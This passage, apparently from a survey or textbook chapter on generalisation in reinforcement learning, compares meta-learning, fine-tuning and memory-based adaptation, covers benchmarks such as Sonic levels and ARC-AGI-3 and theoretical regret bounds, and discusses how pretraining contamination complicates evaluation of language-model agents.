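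Beck and colleagues call the problem few-shot if the agent has a few episodes to adapt and many-shot if it has hundreds or more. They describe two standard few-shot methods that adapt in different ways.

MAML (Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning) adapts by changing the network's weights. The agent collects some episodes $\mathcal{D}_0$ with its starting weights $\theta$, then takes a step in the direction that should increase its return:

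$$\phi_1 = \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta \hat{J}(\mathcal{D}_0, \pi_\theta).$$

Here $\hat{J}$ is the estimated return and $\alpha$ is the step size. The outer loop adjusts $\theta$ to maximise the return of $\phi_1$. The starting policy can be poor, as long as one step of learning turns it into a good one. In the simplest case, the agent adapts during one episode and is scored on the next, so $F = 1$ and $K = 2$.

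RL² uses a recurrent policy that adapts through its memory, which carries over from one episode to the next, while its weights stay fixed. The outer loop is an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that treats the whole series of episodes as one long episode and maximises the total return, so $F = 0$.

In the door game, suppose a MAML agent starts by opening each door with probability 1/4, and one success is enough to make it always return to the same door. In the simplest policy-gradient method, the update is proportional to the return, so a failed try, which earns 0, changes nothing. The agent's chance of success in the second episode is then 7/16, the same as for the agent that picked doors at random with two tries in one episode. An RL² agent can learn to avoid the failed door, which raises the chance to 1/2. MAML can also reach 1/2 if its update compares each return with the average,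 so that a failure makes the agent less likely to open that door again.

MAML can update the policy only after complete episodes, whereas RL² can change the agent's behaviour after every step. According to Beck and colleagues, RL² approximates the best possible policy for the training distribution but often generalises poorly to environments outside it. MAML's inner loop is a general learning algorithm, so under certain conditions it can still make progress in those environments.

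If the reward is behind door 4, the held-out door, an RL² agent might keep opening doors 1 to 3, because it has never practised what to do after all three fail. A MAML agent that still opens door 4 once in 100 episodes will eventually find the reward and learn from it, but finding it takes 100 episodes on average. In a test with $K = 5$, both agents would probably score 0.

Both methods need much more training data than ordinary reinforcement learning. The extra training makes sense if the agent will have to adapt many times, as a robot chef would if its manufacturer sold thousands of copies.

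### Fine-tuning on Sonic levels

A simpler approach is fine-tuning, where an agent is trained normally on the training environments and then keeps updating its weights in the test environment. Unlike MAML, fine-tuning does not prepare the agent for the later updates.

*Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) introduced a benchmark for such methods, built from three Sonic the Hedgehog video games. It has 58 levels, 11 of them for testing. Most test levels contain familiar objects and graphics in a new layout. Researchers can train an agent on the other 47 levels for as long as they like. The agent then plays each test level for 1 million steps, about 18.5 hours of game time, and learns as it plays.

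An episode ends when the agent completes the level, loses a life or runs out of time after 4,500 steps. Reaching the end of a level earns 9,000 points, plus up to 1,000 for speed. The official score is the average return over all episodes in the test, so early failures lower it. The table also shows the score at the end of the test. The algorithms' results are averages over three runs.

| Player | Earlier training | Average score | Final score |
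|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | none | 1,489 | 1,755 |
| PPO, fine-tuned | 47 levels | 3,128 | 3,926 |
| Rainbow | none | 2,749 | 3,706 |
| Rainbow, fine-tuned | 47 levels | 2,969 | 3,704 |
| JERK | none | 1,904 | 2,307 |
| Humans | two hours' practice | 7,438 | not reported |

Earlier training more than doubled PPO's score. For Rainbow, an extension of DQN, it raised the average score by only 220 points, not much more than the variation between runs, and left the final score unchanged. If the training levels helped Rainbow at all, they helped it learn faster, which the final score alone would not have shown.

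The four human players averaged a score of 7,438 after one hour on each test level. The agents had more than 18 times as long and did far worse, so their scores mostly reflect how slowly they learned.

Earlier training can also slow an agent's learning in the test environment. On one level, Star Light Zone Act 3, fine-tuned PPO averaged 1,445 over the test, while PPO without earlier training averaged 2,134. By the end, the fine-tuned agents had caught up, scoring 2,637 against 2,519.

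JERK is a short program that doesn't use the screen image. It tries simple movements and replays the action sequences that earned the most reward. It beat a PPO agent that had no earlier training, and on Hydrocity Zone Act 1 it beat every learning algorithm. Memorising the test level is a legitimate way to do well in an adaptive test, whereas a stored action sequence is useless on a new level in a zero-shot test. Nichol and colleagues acknowledge that mastering a Sonic level takes some memorisation.

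The average in this benchmark gives every episode the same weight, whatever its length. Suppose an agent spends half its steps on long episodes worth 8,000 points and half on episodes a tenth as long, worth 500 points. It then plays ten short episodes for every long one, so its average is only

$$\frac{8{,}000 + 10 \times 500}{11} \approx 1{,}182.$$

With a budget in steps, an agent that dies quickly plays more episodes, and its failures can dominate the average.

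### Adapting through memory alone

Large networks can adapt to complicated environments without changing their weights. DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team trained an agent called AdA in simulated 3D worlds (*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, 2023). Each task has a goal and some rules about how objects combine. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they touch. Some or all of the rules can be hidden, so the agent has to experiment.

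The DeepMind team calls each attempt at a task a trial. A trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds, after which the world resets but the agent keeps its memory. AdA had one to six trials per task during training and up to 13 on each of 1,000 new tasks in the test, where the team scored only the last trial. They repeated the test with different numbers of trials to measure how much AdA gained from extra practice.

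The best possible return in such tasks is hard to know, so the team divided each score by the return of a copy of AdA fine-tuned on the test tasks. A result near 1 means that AdA did about as well with a few trials as it could with extensive training on the same tasks.

AdA improved with more trials on over 80% of the tasks, and the largest gain came from the second trial. With one trial, it did as well as an agent trained only for single trials, so training it to adapt had not made its zero-shot performance worse.

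On 30 hand-designed tasks, AdA improved about as quickly as human players. People could solve a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that required pushing one object with another, which is extremely rare in the training worlds. The comparison of absolute scores is less reliable because the human players reported lag.

AdA's ability to adapt depended on its memory. Networks with attention, which can look up particular moments from the past, learned to adapt in these worlds, but an ordinary recurrent network did not. Larger networks and longer memories helped most when AdA had many trials.

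The scores also leave out the training behind this quick adaptation. AdA trained for 100 billion steps, whereas 13 trials take at most 3,900.

In *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested several methods of this kind in MiniGrid and reported both the average return over all test episodes and the return in the last one. These methods train a network on records of another agent's learning process, so that the network keeps improving as its own history grows. The paper's method, CV-ICRL, also predicts the agent's future return at each step and adds this prediction to the history. The table shows results on 20 new versions of the Unlock task.

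| Method | Average return | Last return | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV-ICRL | 0.966 | 0.969 | 0.2% |
| AD | 0.940 | 0.941 | 4.9% |
| IDT | 0.258 | 0.492 | 72.2% |
| AD-ε | 0.042 | 0.552 | 86.6% |

IDT's average return was six times that of AD-ε, but AD-ε had the higher return in the last episode. That difference is small compared with the variation between tasks, so choosing AD-ε because of it would be risky.

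Instability is the share of episodes in which the return is at least 5% lower than in the previous one. It is meant to show whether an agent loses what it has learned, which a last-episode score can miss. But the formula, $r_i \leq 0.95\, r_{i-1}$, also holds when both returns are 0, so an agent that fails every time would have an instability of 100% even though its return never changes. The high figures for IDT and AD-ε may mostly reflect repeated failure.

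### ARC-AGI-3 and efficiency in unfamiliar games

In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, every action during adaptation can affect the score. The benchmark consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out by experiment what the actions do and what the goal is, then apply this knowledge in later, harder levels.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* compares the number of actions $a$ that the AI takes to complete a level with a human baseline $h$:

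$$\text{level score} = \min\left\{\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,\; 1.15\right\}.$$

The baseline is roughly the median number of actions taken by people who complete the level in their first attempt at the game. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 0.25 on the level, and one that does not complete the level scores 0. The score for a game is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number.

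Suppose a game has five levels, each with a baseline of 10 actions. One agent takes 40, 20, 10, 10 and 10 actions, while another takes the same numbers in reverse order. Their scores are

$$\frac{0.0625 + 2 \times 0.25 + 3 + 4 + 5}{15} \approx 0.84 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1 + 2 + 3 + 4 \times 0.25 + 5 \times 0.0625}{15} \approx 0.49.$$

Both agents take 90 actions, but the one that explores early and then plays efficiently scores better under the rule. The rule is a compromise between counting every mistake equally and counting only the final performance.

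Whether ARC-AGI-3 is an adaptive test depends on how we define an episode. If each level is an episode, the test is adaptive, because the agent learns across several episodes of the same game. If the whole game is one episode, the test is zero-shot for an agent with memory. The label doesn't change the score, but it matters when we compare ARC-AGI-3 with other benchmarks.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best AI systems scored below 1%. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published two much higher scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The two scores come from different test harnesses, the programs that connect a model to the game. A harness passes on what happens in the game, carries out the model's actions, and determines what the model retains from earlier steps.

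Astra played the same games in two harnesses. The Standard harness kept only the notes that Astra chose to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories so that Astra could keep using them. The table shows the scores for several settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
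|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores also used different effort settings, but this hardly matters. At maximum effort, the harnesses still differ by 36 points. The lowest score with the Provider Adapter is far above the highest with the Standard harness.

The dispute about harnesses began before Astra. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did much better when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. According to The Decoder, Sol had scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action. ARC Prize replied that fair comparisons required a standardised test without provider-specific settings. It now reports results from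 both harnesses.

The Standard harness is for comparing models under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter is for showing what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it. A comparison between models should use one harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the comparable figure for Astra was 62.7%.

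Scores from different dates may not be comparable either, because ARC Prize has changed the scoring rule. The old rule used the second-best human player on each level as the baseline and capped level scores at 1. If the second-best player took 8 actions and the median player took 12, an AI that took 20 would score 0.16 under the old rule and 0.36 under the new one.

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI by this measure. But the score counts only actions in the game, and Astra can reason without limit between moves. ARC Prize reports that the 99.9% run cost \$18,817. The games are also deterministic and have fixed goals, so the result does not show that Astra would adapt as efficiently in the real world.

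These results date from September, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197* calls the latest frontier model. Scores on the Provider Adapter version of the benchmark are so close to 100% that it can hardly measure further progress.

### Does poor zero-shot performance limit later adaptation?

An agent that can reuse what it already knows should have less to learn in a new environment. *Before We Adapt* argues that failure to reuse knowledge is a bottleneck for agents that face a long series of changing environments. It is about agents with a world model, a network that predicts the results of their actions. When the rules stay the same and only the layout or location changes, such an agent should be able to keep using its model. If the model's predictions fail even then, the agent has to relearn things it should already know.

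The paper tests this with two algorithms, Dyna-Q and TD-MPC. It trains each model in one room of a four-room grid world and measures its prediction errors in the other rooms, without further learning. The measure is

$$G_c = \log_{10}\frac{E_c}{\bar{E}_{train}},$$

where $E_c$ is the error in room $c$ and $\bar{E}_{train}$ the average error in the training room. A value of 1 means that the error is ten times as large.

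The errors rose in new rooms when the agent observed its position and direction, especially at positions far outside the training range. They stayed much more stable when it observed its distance from nearby obstacles, and were in between when it observed both. The distance measurements suit this test particularly well because they are the same wherever an identical layout appears. A camera on a real robot would mix useful and irrelevant information.

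The experiment shows that a model's predictions can fail even when the rules have not changed. Because it did not let the models adapt, we can't tell from it whether such failures slow later adaptation. If all the positions in a new room are shifted by the same amount, for example, a few steps of experience might correct the error.

Other experiments suggest that zero-shot performance and the ability to adapt can develop separately. Nichol and colleagues trained PPO agents on the 47 Sonic levels and tested them at different points during training. Zero-shot performance on the test levels hardly improved after the first few million steps, but scores after fine-tuning kept rising until about 50 million steps, so the agents were still learning something that helped them adapt. Similarly, AdA gained more from a larger network when it had many trials than when it had only one.

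The argument is more convincing when the test budget is small or the score includes every episode. An agent that starts badly loses return while it relearns and cannot recover it later. A bad start may not affect the score for the final episode of a long test. For example, Rainbow's final score on the Sonic levels was the same with and without earlier training.

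## What theory says about the two kinds of test

We can compare a policy with the best single policy for the whole distribution of contexts, or with the best policy for each separate context. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL*, call a policy optimal in expectation if it matches the first and optimal in instance if it matches the second. With a tolerance of $\varepsilon$, the two conditions are

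$$\max_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathcal{R}(\pi', \mathcal{M}_c)\big] - \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathcal{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}_c)\big] \leq \varepsilon \qquad \text{(in expectation)},$$

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\max_{\pi'} \mathcal{R}(\pi', \mathcal{M}_c)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathcal{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}_c)\big] \leq \varepsilon \qquad \text{(in instance)}.$$

The two conditions differ only in whether we take the maximum before or after averaging. In the second, the standard is the best policy for each context, so it is at least as demanding as the first.

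In the four-door game with one try, every policy earns 1/4 on average. The best policy for each instance opens the right door and earns 1, and no zero-shot policy can close this gap of 3/4. Because every policy has the same average, even an untrained one is optimal in expectation, so optimality in expectation does not always mean that an agent has learned anything.

### Without practice in the test environment

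Ye and colleagues prove that some collections of environments keep every zero-shot policy a fixed distance from optimality in instance. Their proof uses the door game with any number of doors. If door $i$ is the right one with probability $p_i$, and the policy opens it with probability $q_i$, then

$$\text{expected return} = \sum_i p_i q_i \leq \max_i p_i.$$

The best policy for each instance earns 1, so any single policy falls short of that on average by at least $1 - \max_i p_i$. With 100 equally likely doors, the minimum shortfall is 0.99. If one of four doors is right in 70% of episodes, it is 0.3.

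Optimality in expectation is a more realistic goal for a zero-shot test. Ye and colleagues propose an algorithm for it, OMERM (Optimistic Model-based Empirical Risk Minimization). Empirical risk minimisation, the standard approach in supervised learning, picks the function with the lowest average loss on the training examples. OMERM similarly looks for the policy with the highest average return over $n$ training environments.

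The algorithm does this in rounds. In each round, it estimates the transitions and rewards of every training environment from the moves so far. It adds a bonus to the value of actions it has rarely tried, which encourages it to try them and shrinks as it learns more about them. It then finds the policy with the highest average estimated return and runs that policy for one episode in each environment. At the end, it returns one of the policies from these rounds, picked at random.

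With probability at least 2/3, this policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best single policy if the number of training environments is of order

$$n \sim \frac{\log \mathcal{N}}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ measures the complexity of the policy class. It is the number of policies we would need to list so that every policy in the class is very similar to one on the list.

A simpler case shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose there are $|\Pi|$ possible policies and all returns lie between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a policy's average over $n$ training environments is more than $\varepsilon/2$ away from its true expected return is at most $2e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}$. The chance that this happens to any of the policies is at most $|\Pi|$ times as large. To keep it below $\delta$, we need

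$$n \geq \frac{2 \ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

If no average is off by more than $\varepsilon/2$, the policy with the best training average is within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy overall. For 1,000 policies with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, about 2,120 environments are enough. Increasing the number of policies to a million raises this to only about 3,500. Halving $\varepsilon$ for the original 1,000 policies raises it to about 8,480. The full proof follows the same pattern but adds an error term, because the algorithm also has to learn how each training environment works.

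The bound is very loose for neural networks. For a smooth policy with $d$ adjustable parameters, $\log \mathcal{N}$ is roughly proportional to $d$. With a million parameters and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is therefore on the order of 100 million environments, whereas IMPALA agents in CoinRun almost closed the generalisation gap with 16,000 levels. The bound has to hold for every distribution, including the least favourable, so we cannot use it to predict how many levels a particular game needs.

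### How much it helps to know the distribution

If the agent can practise in the test environment for $K$ episodes, it can approach optimality in instance, the highest expected return possible in that environment. Its regret is the total reward it loses over those episodes compared with the best policy for that environment. Ye and colleagues ask how far earlier training can reduce the regret. The most an agent could learn from training is the exact distribution of environments, so they compare an algorithm that knows the distribution with one that doesn't.

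Ye and colleagues prove that, for some collections of environments, this knowledge can reduce regret to no less than 1/16 of the uninformed algorithm's as $K$ grows. The constant comes from multiplying two rough bounds of 1/4, and they conjecture that the true value could be close to 1, which would make the knowledge almost useless in the long run.

The proof uses bandits, which are environments with a single state and one action per episode. Each action has an unknown average reward between 0 and 1, and individual rewards are noisy. The uninformed algorithm, called UCB, adds a bonus to each action's average reward so far, with larger bonuses for actions it has tried less often, and picks the action with the highest total.

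Suppose one action looks slightly worse than the best. In another possible bandit, almost identical to this one, that action is the best. The distribution gives some probability to every region of possible bandits, so even an algorithm given the distribution must try the action many times to rule out the other bandit. Training provides a fixed amount of information, but the amount the agent needs keeps growing with $K$.

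This argument does not apply to the door game, where the versions are clearly different and the rewards have no noise. An agent that knows exactly one door is right can stop exploring once it finds that door, which keeps its total expected regret at 1.5. UCB would keep returning to the other doors and its regret would grow without limit, so knowing the collection of environments reduces regret by far more than a constant factor.

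### A shortlist of policies

Training can help a great deal when the number of test episodes is fixed. Ye and colleagues show this with the algorithm PCE (Policy Collection-Elimination), which prepares a shortlist of policies during training and tries policies from it during the test.

In training, PCE samples a set of environments, learns a near-optimal policy for each and measures how well every policy does in all of them. It then builds the shortlist by repeatedly adding the policy that works in the most environments not yet covered, along with its expected return. In the test, the agent follows the policy with the highest expected return on the list. If the average return it gets differs from the expected return by more than chance could explain, the agent eliminates that policy and tries the next.

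Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{C(\mathbb{D})\, K} + C(\mathbb{D}).$$

$C(\mathbb{D})$ is the smallest number of environments whose combined probability under the distribution $\mathbb{D}$ is at least $1 - 1/\sqrt{K}$. Suppose three environments have probabilities of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.08, and 1,000 rare ones share the remaining 0.07 equally. For $K = 100$, the environments must cover a probability of 0.9, so $C(\mathbb{D}) = 3$. For $K = 10{,}000$, they must cover 0.99, which takes the three common environments and 858 rare ones, so $C(\mathbb{D}) = 861$. An agent without a good policy for a rare environment loses more in total in a longer test, so its shortlist has to cover more of the rare environments.

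The square root comes from the time it takes to detect a bad policy. Random variation in an average over $\tau$ episodes is of order $1/\sqrt{\tau}$, so a policy can lose about $\sqrt{\tau}$ in total before the agent notices. If the agent uses $L$ policies for $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_L$ episodes, these losses add up to at most

$$\sqrt{\tau_1} + \dots + \sqrt{\tau_L} \leq \sqrt{L(\tau_1 + \dots + \tau_L)} = \sqrt{LK},$$

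and $L$ is at most about $C(\mathbb{D})$, up to a logarithmic factor. The agent always follows the policy with the highest listed return, so it is unlikely to settle for a policy that performs as promised when a better one is available.

An agent that learns from scratch has a worst-case regret of order $\sqrt{SAHK}$, where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $H$ the number of steps per episode and $K$ the number of episodes. With 10,000 states, 5 actions and 20 steps per episode, $SAH$ is a million. If there are only 100 possible environments, PCE reduces the leading term of the regret by a factor of $\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000/100} = 100$. Ye and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better than PCE on the hardest distributions.

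PCE can still be wasteful in an easy case. In the door game with $K = 10{,}000$, its elimination rule rejects a door only after 33 failures, because it allows for noise that this game doesn't have. The agent tries 1.5 wrong doors on average, so its expected regret is about 50. It would be 1.5 if the agent rejected each wrong door after one failure.

All of these results assume that the training and test environments are drawn independently from the same distribution. Ye and colleagues leave changes in the distribution to future work, so their guarantees do not cover extrapolation or the door game with door 4 held out. The results also assume that the total expected reward in an episode is at most 1, which mainly sets the scale. If returns go up to 10, a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ corresponds to one point.

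### Environments that are easy to tell apart

Mutti and Tamar (2024), in *Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that, after training, knows every environment in a finite set of $m$ but not which one it faces in the test. They require low regret in every environment, whereas Ye and colleagues average over the distribution.

Even if the agent knows the set of environments perfectly, its regret over $K$ episodes still grows with $\sqrt{K}$ in the worst case, as it would without training. Regret grows only with $\log K$ if the environments are separated, meaning that for any two of them, the agent can reliably reach a state where some action leads to clearly different next states. Going from 10,000 to a million episodes multiplies $\sqrt{K}$ by 10 but $\log K$ by only 1.5.

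An earlier algorithm achieves this by repeatedly picking two candidate environments, testing the action that best distinguishes them and discarding the less likely one. Once one candidate remains, the agent follows the best policy for it. The bound on the algorithm's regret grows with $m^2 \log(mK)$. Mutti and Tamar prove that no algorithm can avoid regret proportional to $m$ when separation is the only assumption.

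The agent can identify the environment faster if the set has more structure. A film recommender could first find out which genre a new user likes and then test individual films within that genre. With 100 users in 10 groups of 10, the factor $m^2 = 10{,}000$ in the bound falls to $10^2 + 10^2 = 200$. If each test eliminated half of the remaining candidates, the corresponding factor would be about 7.

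### Similar environments can still be hard

So far, the difficulty has been that different environments need different policies. In *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) show that generalisation can require an extremely large number of queries to the environments even when one policy is optimal in all of them.

In their construction, every environment has the same deterministic transitions, and the reward for any move differs by only about $1/H$ between environments, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. Each environment is easy to solve separately, and one policy earns the best possible return from the starting state in all of them. Yet any algorithm that finds a policy within 1/4 of the best simple (linear) one, with probability at least 1/2, needs a number of trial moves of order

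$$\min\{|A|^H, 2^d\},$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $d$ is the number of features that describe a state and action.

The simulation lemma, a classical result, shows that if the rewards in two environments differ by at most $\xi$ per step, the return of any policy differs by at most $\xi H$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. With 20 steps and $\xi = 0.001$, this is 0.02, so a policy that works well in one environment works well in all of them. With $\xi = 1/20$, the difference can be as large as 1, which is the full range of returns. Environments with similar rewards at every step can therefore reward very different behaviour over an episode.

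The proof arranges the states in a tree, where each sequence of actions follows a different path. Only one path works in every environment, and the small differences in reward are enough to make it hard to find. Each environment is easy to solve on its own, but those solutions do not show which path works in all of them, so an algorithm may have to try almost every path.

This doesn't contradict the guarantee for OMERM. A tree with two actions and 20 steps has over a million states, and the number of episodes in OMERM's guarantee grows with the square of the number of states.

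Malik and colleagues then make the problem manageable by requiring one policy to be near-optimal from every state in every environment, not only from the starting state. Their algorithm, GenRL, can then build this policy one step at a time. At each step, it samples $n$ environments, tries every action and adds the immediate reward to an estimate of the best return available afterwards. It averages these totals over the environments and keeps the action with the highest average.

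This averaging only makes sense under the stronger condition. Without it, the best return available afterwards might require a different policy in each environment, so the average could be higher than any single policy can achieve. This is the same difference between optimality in instance and in expectation as in the door game, except that it appears partway through an episode. If one policy is best from every state, it achieves all of these returns and the difference disappears.

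GenRL needs

$$n = \frac{H^2}{\varepsilon^2} \ln\frac{2H|A|}{\delta}$$

sampled environments per step. With two actions, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, an episode length of 20 requires about 12 million episodes in total, more than the roughly one million possible paths. With 40 steps, GenRL needs about 103 million episodes, but there are now about a trillion paths.

Malik and colleagues acknowledge that this positive result applies to a very restricted setting. All the environments must have the same states and the same deterministic transitions, and the algorithm needs good estimates of the best return from any state.

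### Recorded data and nearby contexts

Recent theory extends these ideas to offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from recorded data and can't try actions itself. In *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove that records from several contexts, pooled without labels, look exactly like records from a single "average" environment. The best memoryless policy for this average environment can perform poorly in the real ones.

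In their example, two actions each earn 0 on average over two contexts, but the records cover each action only in the context where it earns 1. A third action earns 0.5 on average, but the records cover it only in the context where it earns 0. An algorithm that learns from the pooled records therefore rejects the third action, which has the highest average.

Wang and colleagues avoid this by evaluating policies separately in each context and then choosing one that does well on average. They also subtract a penalty from the estimated value of actions with little data. The resulting error has two parts. One shrinks as the number of contexts grows, and the other depends on how well the records from each context cover the best policy's behaviour. If every context has good coverage and $b$ recorded episodes, the error is roughly of order

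$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{b}}$$

for $n$ contexts, ignoring other factors. With 100 contexts and 10,000 episodes from each, the two terms are 0.1 and 0.01, so recording more episodes from the same contexts would hardly help. Like Ye and colleagues, they aim only for optimality in expectation when the agent cannot practise in the test environment.

If contexts vary smoothly, an algorithm can also use one context to estimate what happens in others. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) linearly approximates how transitions and rewards change near a training context, and uses the approximation to generate extra training data. Suppose a push increases an object's speed by $1/\text{mass}$. Around a mass of 1, the linear approximation is $2 - \text{mass}$. For a mass of 1.1 it gives 0.9, close to the true value of 0.909, but for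 a mass of 2 it gives 0 when the true value is 0.5. The method can therefore extend training only to nearby contexts.

Another option is to train several policies and use each one where it works. *Formalizing and Estimating Task-Space Complexity for Zero-shot Generalization* examines how many training contexts are needed so that, for every test context, a policy trained in at least one of them loses no more than a chosen amount of return. In the door game, four contexts are needed, because a policy that always opens one door earns nothing when the reward is behind another. Using these policies in a zero-shot test requires knowing which context the agent faces.

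The paper measures the loss relative to the policy's return in its own training context, which is easier to calculate than the best possible return in every test context. The two baselines can give considerably different results. If a policy earns 10 where it trained and 5 in the test context, it has lost 5 by the paper's measure. But if the best possible return in the test context is 8, the policy is only 3 short of optimality in instance.

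### Is fine-tuning necessary?

Ye and colleagues claim that an agent must fine-tune in the test environment to perform well there, but their proof supports this only for some collections of environments. Small changes to the door game show what the proof depends on.

| Version of the door game | Best zero-shot policy | Best policy for each instance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right door hidden, one try | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
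| Right door hidden, one try, door 1 right in 70% of episodes | 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Right door hidden, two tries with memory | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Right door hidden, four tries with memory | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Number of the right door visible | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Door 1 always right, only the doors' colours vary | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The claim holds when the context is hidden, different contexts require different actions, and the agent cannot find out in time which context it faces. Ye and colleagues assume that an agent can identify its environment only by interacting with it. If the agent can see the context, one policy can take the right action in each context, so the two standards of optimality are the same. They are also the same if one policy is best in every context, as in the pole-balancing task of Doshi-Velez and Konidaris.

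An agent may not find a good zero-shot policy even when one exists, especially if its training left out some contexts, such as door 4. But with enough varied training, agents can do very well without fine-tuning, as the IMPALA agents did in CoinRun.

Memory can also replace fine-tuning when episodes are long enough. In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and Jin (2021) prove that, under mild conditions, a policy trained in simulators with varying physical parameters can succeed in the real world without real-world training. They emphasise the importance of memory, which the policies in Ye and colleagues' analysis lack within an episode.

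Even in the hard cases, the agent needs information from the test environment but not necessarily new network weights, because agents such as RL² adapt through memory alone.

Ye and colleagues also advise developers who cannot tolerate large regret to train in an environment close to the target instead of a diverse set of environments. This makes sense if the relevant differences between environments are hidden from the agent and require opposite actions. It would have been poor advice for CoinRun, where agents trained on more levels did better on new ones.

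## Applying the definition to language-model agents

A language model is a neural network that is first trained to predict text from a very large collection of documents. This stage is called pretraining. To use the model as an agent, developers give it a written description of the situation and carry out the action it writes in reply. They can then train it further by reinforcement learning, using rewards from the environment.

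### What the parts of the definition become

The context can be a single task or a whole environment. In a simulated online shop, each shopping instruction is a context. In a collection that includes a shop, a household and a puzzle game, the context also determines which of them the agent faces. For an agent trained on shopping, "unseen contexts" could mean new shopping instructions or a kitchen, and the kitchen is much further from its training.

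The definition requires the same set of actions in every context, but a shopping environment accepts commands such as "search" and "click", while a household one accepts "open" and "heat". We can meet the requirement by counting any text as an action and having each environment reject text that isn't a valid command. The agent then has to find out which commands work as part of its task.

The policy has memory because the model reads the instruction, its earlier actions and the environment's outputs before each action. It can therefore respond to a failed command without any change to its weights.

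The training contexts are much harder to specify. $C_{train}$ should cover everything the agent has learned from, including the pretraining text, which may contain a test environment's source code, descriptions of its rules or solutions to its tasks. Nobody has published a full list of the text these models were trained on. When a paper calls an environment "unseen", this therefore usually means only that it was not used in the reinforcement learning stage.

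The step budget has the same blind spot. In one experiment described below, agents train for 150 updates, each based on 16 tasks with 8 attempts per task. With at most 50 steps per attempt, that is

$$150 \times 16 \times 8 \times 50 = 960{,}000 \text{ steps.}$$

Even if the agent generated the maximum of 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at every step, it would produce about 490 million tokens. Models in the Qwen family, which many of these studies use, were pretrained on up to 36 trillion tokens, tens of thousands of times as many. We can't simply add the two numbers, because learning from text differs from acting in an environment, but $N_s$ clearly leaves out most of the training.

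### How pretraining can leak the test

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models had already seen popular sets of mathematics problems by showing each model the first 60% of a problem and checking whether it could reproduce the rest word for word.

| Problem set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
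| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two sets appeared after the Qwen2.5 models, so they act as a control. They show how rarely a model can guess the wording of a problem it has not read. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing only 60% of each problem's text.

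Contamination affects conclusions about reinforcement learning. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose noticeably, while Llama hardly benefited or got worse. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave a steady improvement. They conclude that the random rewards had helped Qwen retrieve answers it had memorised. Contamination may not explain the whole difference, because the arithmetic problems differ in kind from those in MATH-500. Still, a rising score on MATH-500 is poor evidence that this model has learned to reason.

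### The base model as a baseline

For a game-playing agent, the random floor shows what a policy without skill would score. A language model that typed random text would almost never produce a valid command, so its floor would be close to zero and easy to beat. A more useful baseline is the same model before the reinforcement learning stage, usually called the base model. If $J_e(\pi)$ is the average score of policy $\pi$ in environment $e$, the gain is

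$$\text{gain}_e = J_e(\pi_{RL}) - J_e(\pi_{base}).$$

A negative gain means training has damaged an ability the model already had. The usual generalisation gap is less informative here because the difference between scores in a shop and a kitchen mostly reflects which environment is harder.

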